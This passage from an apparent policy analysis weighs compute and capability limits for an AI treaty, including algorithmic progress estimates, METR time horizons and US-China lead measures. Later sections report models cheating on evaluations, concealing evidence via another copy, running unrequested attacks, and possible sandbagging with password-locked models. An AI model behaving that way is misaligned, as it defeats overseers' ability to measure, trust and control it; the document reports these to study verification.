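| 20 | 0.8 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60 | 0.6 | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

If a limit of 10^24 FLOP had taken effect when DeepSeek-V3 came out, developers could have legally matched that model 13 months later at the slowest of these rates and within four months at the fastest.

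The parties could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, the 16 H100s their draft allows to run unmonitored would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the threshold fell, inspectors could still track new chips and shut down known sites, at greater cost, but finding hidden sites would become impractical.

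Better methods also shorten breakout time. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when a treaty begins would take a ninth of that two years later, and the country with 100,000 chips could reach it in about three days.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The study left out post-training, which has since become much more important.

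*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and a broader measure of capability. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It then estimated how much capability rises with compute among models of the same family, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The main result was a sixfold gain a year from better methods, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with intervals that ran from 2 to 50 across model families. Two other ways of estimating the gain gave 10 and 20.

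MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, gives the highest figure. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model first reaches it. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each level, he fitted a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. The median result was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

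The method is sensitive to individual models. At one capability level, the line implied a gain of 30,000 times a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first using a great deal of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later using far less. One reader objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and still got a median gain of 16 times a year, though the average fell to 44. The reader then withdrew that criticism and agreed that three times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

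Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace were typical, training efficiency would increase about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, the decline in the compute needed to do something a model has already done. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know the goal is achievable and can train on text written by the earlier model. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the highest capability achievable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers would need to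 know what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, since older models can soon reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes better methods look responsible for nearly all the progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar gap for language models. Over the period it covers, advances shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient, yet the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The second figure also includes techniques particular to one developer or model.

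Finally, the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmark scores can rise because developers have trained for the tests. The Epoch AI survey, whose author worked on several of these studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its best guess is a factor of ten a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. That seems a reasonable figure to plan with, as long as the plans account for the wide range.

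The right rate for a treaty depends on how high its limit is. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, developers would be catching up with capabilities that existing models had already demonstrated, and could use those models to do it. Scher's higher rates are relevant in that case. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, developers would initially be at the frontier, with no better models to copy. The MIRI draft's low limit might therefore lose effectiveness fastest at first, then more slowly as permitted models approached the best models from before the limit.

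### Capability that the training total misses

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 also performed about as well as Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. A regulator that ranked the three models by training compute would have put GPT-5 last.

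Post-training is one reason. Epoch AI's survey includes estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would, and that early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about ten times the compute. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data. Including it would therefore barely change a model's compute total, even though post-training greatly improves what the model can do. Some newer models, including Grok 4, use much more compute for post-training.

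Computation used to run a model doesn't count towards its training total, so a developer could stay under the limit and still get better answers by letting the model reason for hours or by running many attempts. Barnett points out that this is less worrying if dangerous results require so much computation that only large, already monitored data centres can supply it. But some harmful tasks may not require that much. Scher mentions a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks at a cost of about $24 each.

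Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation does not produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing model, so under a cap it would only help developers match that model with less compute.

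Distributed training leaves the number of operations roughly the same but makes them harder to find. If engineers can train one model across many sites, they could use 63 sets of 16 H100s as a cluster of about 1,000, and each set would be small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. On the assumptions of the breakout example, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, plus any time lost to slow connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that it can deliver text to users but cannot efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. This would require physical access to the chips, so it would not help with undeclared sites. For those, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

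### Would a cap slow algorithmic research?

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A cap would stop that growth, and further progress would have to come from better methods. Measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, progress would continue at about 40 percent of its former pace if methods improved threefold a year, and at about 60 percent if they improved tenfold. These figures assume that the cap would not slow the search for better methods. There is a good argument that it would, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

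Some methods also help only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

Experiments give this idea some support. One paper that Epoch AI discusses compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At 10^23 FLOP, the projected total gain from all the changes in the study exceeds 20,000 times, and most of it comes from switching to the transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of data. Much of what looked like steady invention may have been existing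 ideas becoming more effective as compute grew, and a cap on compute would end those gains. The evidence is thin because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond that.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to a direct test. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers typically achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematics, the scores achievable with the same compute kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with 60-fold yearly gains in all skills, but they are consistent with very fast gains in some, which may be the ones a rival cares about.

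There are also reasons to think research would continue at a good pace. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers can improve data without larger training runs. A cap on the size of training runs also does not limit their number. With the 100,000 chips in the breakout example, a laboratory could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP every seven hours, or more than 1,200 a year, and each would test an idea at the largest scale the treaty allowed. To restrict the compute available for research, governments would have to limit chips as well.

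No government has imposed such a cap, so all of this evidence is indirect. It suggests that a cap would slow algorithmic progress, especially at the frontier, but not that progress would stop.

### A fixed number in a changing field

A compute limit does worse than the nuclear criterion did on the fourth test, which is whether a level holds as technology improves. McNamara's requirement for Minuteman launchers less than doubled in response to Soviet defences and missiles, which were large objects that American intelligence could look for. If new ideas and datasets make compute three times as effective each year, a compute limit becomes nine times looser in two years, and a rival may never see those ideas and datasets.

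Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate. If they lowered the limit threefold a year and methods improved 20-fold a year, after two years the limit would be 44 times looser than they intended. If they lowered it 20-fold a year and methods improved only threefold, it would be 44 times too strict and would ban models they had meant to allow. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A government might learn of the next such advance only after a rival had used it.

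For this reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and his colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary for any pause lasting more than a few months. Research restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, and governments would have to accept surveillance of scientists, which a compute limit alone does not require. Without these restrictions, a compute limit that both sides considered safe when they signed could be out of date before the first scheduled review.

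## Evaluated capability as a limit

Evaluated capability is what testers find that a model can do. It is closer than training compute to what worries a government, which is what a rival could do with AI, such as breaking into a power company's network or designing a weapon. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on tests, for example, but ranking the two by training compute would not put it ahead. A limit on a dangerous ability would also keep its meaning when better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. Even the MIRI treaty's drafters would have preferred a limit of this kind.

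### Building a threshold

Setting a limit on evaluated capability starts with choosing a harmful ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, singles out sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research and development (R&D) without human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen much the same abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves its highest cyber level, Critical, for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic also assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own research.

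Testers then need a safe substitute for the harmful act. Nobody can let a model attack a real electricity grid, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal. For biological weapons, the substitute less closely resembles the real act. Testers can ask a model difficult questions about laboratory work, or compare people who have its help with people who do not, but they cannot have anyone make the weapon.

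The third step, called elicitation, is to draw out the model's best performance. A model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each of its main tasks and checks whether the model had enough room to finish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this usually takes at least one to two weeks.

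Testers also need to remove safeguards, because otherwise the results reflect the safeguards more than the model's capability. AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after switching off the filters that block hacking requests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an attack through a software supplier in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, against 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were not among those permitted.

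Finally, the pass mark is usually a matter of judgement. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The two statements are compatible, because CB-2 concerns novel weapons. But a foreign government could reasonably have concluded from the same evidence that the model had crossed it.

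A company threshold also serves a different purpose from a treaty limit. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, and began releasing it two days later in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. When a model reaches that level, OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards but may still own and sell it. Those safeguards protect the public from misuse by customers. They would reassure a rival government much less, since a state that controlled the developer could use the model without them. A treaty would have to limit who may possess the ability, which none of these company levels does.

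### Time horizons

The nearest thing to a general scale of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do most of the tasks in its collection, which has over a hundred, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

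p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would have an 80 percent chance on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a two-hour horizon at 80 percent. A treaty limit would therefore have to name a success rate as well as a length.

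A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon may still fail at tasks a person can do in two hours. METR puts the horizon of GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals in the comparison knew nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. The tasks also have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

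In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. Some had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

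In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

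For a rival, a limit set in hours of skilled work could be a fair guide to cyber capability but a poor one to most other military uses. Finding a flaw in a program resembles METR's tasks, because an attack either works or fails and the model can keep trying. Planning a military campaign is closer to the tasks on which models did badly.

### Automated AI research as a trigger

Of the abilities proposed as triggers, the most common is automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class research 100 times faster than a person. Even if AI development sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They fear that the leading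 state could use this to reach a strategic monopoly, an advantage large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. They also fear that the state could lose control of the resulting AI.

Hendrycks later drew a more concrete red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He expected a recursion to take months and rivals to be able to notice and sabotage it. This red line depends on use as well as capability, so a state could own a model capable of running the research without crossing the line if it did not use the model that way.

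Anthropic's test has a lower, numerical threshold, which is a twofold speed-up from AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

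METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between mid-August and late October. The fullest account of its estimates outside the original, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), includes several that measure slightly different things:

| Estimated speed-up | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Benchmark scores in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 |
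| 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores including newer, unreleased models |
| About 2 (plausible range 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks |
| 12 | Informal polls in which staff estimated their own productivity |

The benchmark figures compare how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. It treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 might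 also have been unusually slow, it cautioned, which would make any later period look fast. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

A line at two falls within all of these ranges, so people who had seen much of the same evidence could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR took her colleagues' findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration",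 in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic may have doubled its pace without starting a recursion, and so without crossing Hendrycks's red line. Its researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

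This is close to MIRI's main objection to the red line. If the speed-up rises smoothly, a state can take many small steps, none of which clearly justifies a response. The ability to automate research also comes with general ability, so a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if its developer only wanted to sell a programming tool. A line drawn early enough to be safe would therefore cover ordinary commercial products, while one drawn at the deployment of automated researchers would leave a rival almost no time to respond. MIRI adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill.

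Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that by most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Courts also apply an imprecise standard, "reasonable", every day. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations, and they hope that inspections would eventually allow earlier and more exact lines.

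They are right that a trigger can be useful without an exact number. A government with good information could probably tell a twofold speed-up from a tenfold one, because the difference is large. The comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing. A country notices when its power grid goes down, whereas a laboratory can hand a little more of its research to AI every month without any event that a rival could identify. The months may also provide less time than they seem to. METR needed 11 weeks to estimate the speed-up at one company that had invited it in. At ten times the normal pace, a laboratory would do about two years' worth of research in that time.

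### How large the measurement error is

METR (2026) ran into serious trouble when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how testers score such attempts:

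| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would give it a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a treaty banned models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would comply under the first scoring rule but not the other two.

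METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That was a sensible way to reach a decision, but a rival government would have had to accept OpenAI's own numbers.

There is also no neutral way to score the cheating. Stealing the answer should count as failure if the test is meant to show whether Sol can do a programmer's job. But a tester who wants to know whether Sol is dangerous is trying to find out, among other things, whether it can break out of a test and read hidden files.

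The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. Both results date from the same day. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, which is right for ranking them. A rival assessing a threat would care more about the higher score, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best.

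A model's measured capability also depends on the tasks used to test it. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, although the models themselves had not changed. If a treaty set a fixed time-horizon limit, a revision of this size could put a signatory's existing model over it.

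### When a test runs out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026, about 14 months later, Astra had scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The comparison between the two scores is slightly rough because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

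Astra also came close to the limit of what one collection of tasks can measure about how well models do without first reasoning in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could narrow its horizon on those tasks only to between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models might exceed seven minutes by 2028. A negotiator who used that forecast to set a limit with a comfortable margin would have had to reopen the talks within months.

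When tests approach saturation, evaluators tend to rely on weaker evidence. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The card also reported how much faster staff felt they worked. In its review of the earlier risk report, METR thought a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

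A saturated test can be mistaken for a level beyond which more capability stops mattering, because both produce a curve that flattens. McNamara's damage table flattened because the Soviet Union had few large cities left to destroy. Scores on FrontierMath flattened because it had only 43 problems, though there was more mathematics to do and a better mathematician would still have been useful. By May 2026, METR regarded measurements above 16 hours on its time-horizon scale as unreliable because it had too few long tasks. When it added longer ones, it found that horizons were still growing at about the old rate, so the apparent ceiling had come from its set of tasks.

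### What a rival can find out

All these errors arise even when the developer helps the tester. A rival government would have less access, because the strongest models are often not on sale. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were important to METR's conclusion, since an observer who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed. A foreign government that bought access to a public model and tested it thoroughly would learn only what the developer could do some months earlier.

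Test results also go out of date. MIRI notes that even after competent testing, a developer can extend a model's abilities through further training or a better scaffold, in ways that nobody fully foresaw. Inspectors would have to retest the model after each significant change, or set the capability limit low enough to leave room for later improvements. The parties would probably disagree about how much room to leave.

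Some models can tell that they are being tested. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including by trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because such open misbehaviour is easy to catch. It worried more about later models that misbehaved less openly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary testing before release could not establish whether they had, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

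A treaty could give a company or state a reason to make its model look weak, if a high score meant losing the model. Today companies usually gain from high scores, which attract customers, so testers can count on their help with elicitation. Under the treaty, a developer could instead hand over an earlier version, provide a poor scaffold, or train the model to fail dangerous tasks unless the request contained a password. Although a high score proves that a model has an ability, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit it. The nuclear powers faced a milder form of this problem, since no one could hide the existence of a missile in plain view.

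Even friendly evaluations come with conditions that a rival would find hard to accept. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had not changed its conclusions, but it told the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The limits were more visible at Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster.

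McCandlish's argument would apply more strongly between the United States and China. If Chinese inspectors saw enough evidence to be convinced that an American laboratory had not automated its research, they might also learn from it how to automate their own. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that an AI system could inspect the laboratory instead. It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying, so that no foreign official saw the secrets. Both governments would still have to evaluate the inspecting model first, to satisfy themselves that it was honest and competent.

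### Capability and the five tests

A capability threshold is a better measure of security than compute, provided that it is tied to a specific danger. Like a limit on training compute, it does not account for how many copies of a model a country can run, and an evaluation score does not show whether an army can use the model. Verification is the weakest point, because a rival can confirm that a public model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably confirm that an unreleased model lacks it.

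Cyberattack is perhaps the best candidate for an ability that a state could have enough of. A government that was sure it could disable an enemy's electricity and water supplies might gain little from being able to do so twice over, much as McNamara saw little use in more warheads. But the government could not be sure, because defenders who find a flaw can repair it, possibly with the help of a similar model, and the attacker may not know until the attack fails. Some attacks might still stay available for a long time, since software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years, as Hendrycks and his colleagues point out. Automated AI research is an even poorer candidate, because its appeal is that each improvement helps to produce the next.

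Unlike a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a definition such as "can run AI research without people" does not loosen as technology improves, but the tests for it become outdated. The parties would need new tests every year or so. Each time, they would have to agree that the new tests measured the same ability at the same level, and at least one party would probably gain from a different answer.

Both sides can stay below a capability ceiling at the same time, since one country's restraint does not prevent the other's. It is less clear whether they would want to. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary halt partly because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. A ceiling on cyber skill would also limit defense, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the engineers who repair them. If a state needs such a model to protect its own hospitals and power stations,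 the ceiling may be below the minimum it needs. Automated AI research is easier to give up together, because neither country needs it to defend itself unless the other has it.

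## The size of a lead over a rival

American officials usually say that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI, and seldom say how capable its AI would have to be to be enough. A lead is an appealing goal because nobody has to work out in advance what AI will be able to do in a war. But a lead can be stated in months, test scores or compute, and these units can give very different impressions of the same rivalry.

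### Months and points

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Converting points into months takes some judgement. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4, a gap of about 8 points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points equals six to seven months. However, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher than Kimi, was only five months older, while GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, was more than eight months older. Companies release models in jumps, so comparing a model with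 the rival that scored just above it understates the gap, and comparing it with the one just below overstates it, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those. The scores are also uncertain, and the ranges that Epoch AI gives for Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

Percentages are a worse measure, because a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which sounds like a tie. But on Epoch AI's scale, Kimi was about 5 percent behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and a year of progress at the frontier adds only about 9 percent.

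The gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The two gaps are easy to confuse because many of the best open models are Chinese, but American companies release open models too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models private. If they do, open models could fall further behind closed ones while China catches up with the United States.

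All these figures depend on what companies release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

Test scores also don't measure safeguards, so a model that is months behind may still be easier to misuse. Anthropic cites a test in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

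### Ratios of compute

The American advantage looks much larger in chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* puts total American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's in 2025. ChinaTalk reports a ratio of 16 to 1 between the two countries' leading companies, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to 1.

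The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how long a lead this compute ought to produce. According to ChinaTalk, it reckons that 16 times the compute should be worth about 13 months, judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the lead grows far more slowly than the ratio. If the institute's estimate is right, a ratio of R is worth

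lead in months = 13 × log(R) ÷ log(16)

and each doubling of the ratio adds about three and a quarter months.

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Lead by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | 5 | 7.5 months |
| Total computing capacity, 2025 | 10 | 11 months |
| Compute of the leading companies, including rented chips | 16 | 13 months |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25 | 15 months |

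The measured lead of about seven months is roughly half the 13 months that the institute's ratio implies. The institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. ChinaTalk argues that following closely has other advantages. For example, a company that waits a few months can often buy the same training data for much less, and it can copy methods that others have already shown to work.

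The AI Futures Project expected an even shorter lead, of three to six months through 2028, despite its five-to-one ratio. Competing American companies split the country's chips among them, so it forecasts that the largest American project will have only 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. It assumes that China will start to concentrate its chips in 2026 and put 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national project. The ratio between the two largest projects would then be at most two to one.

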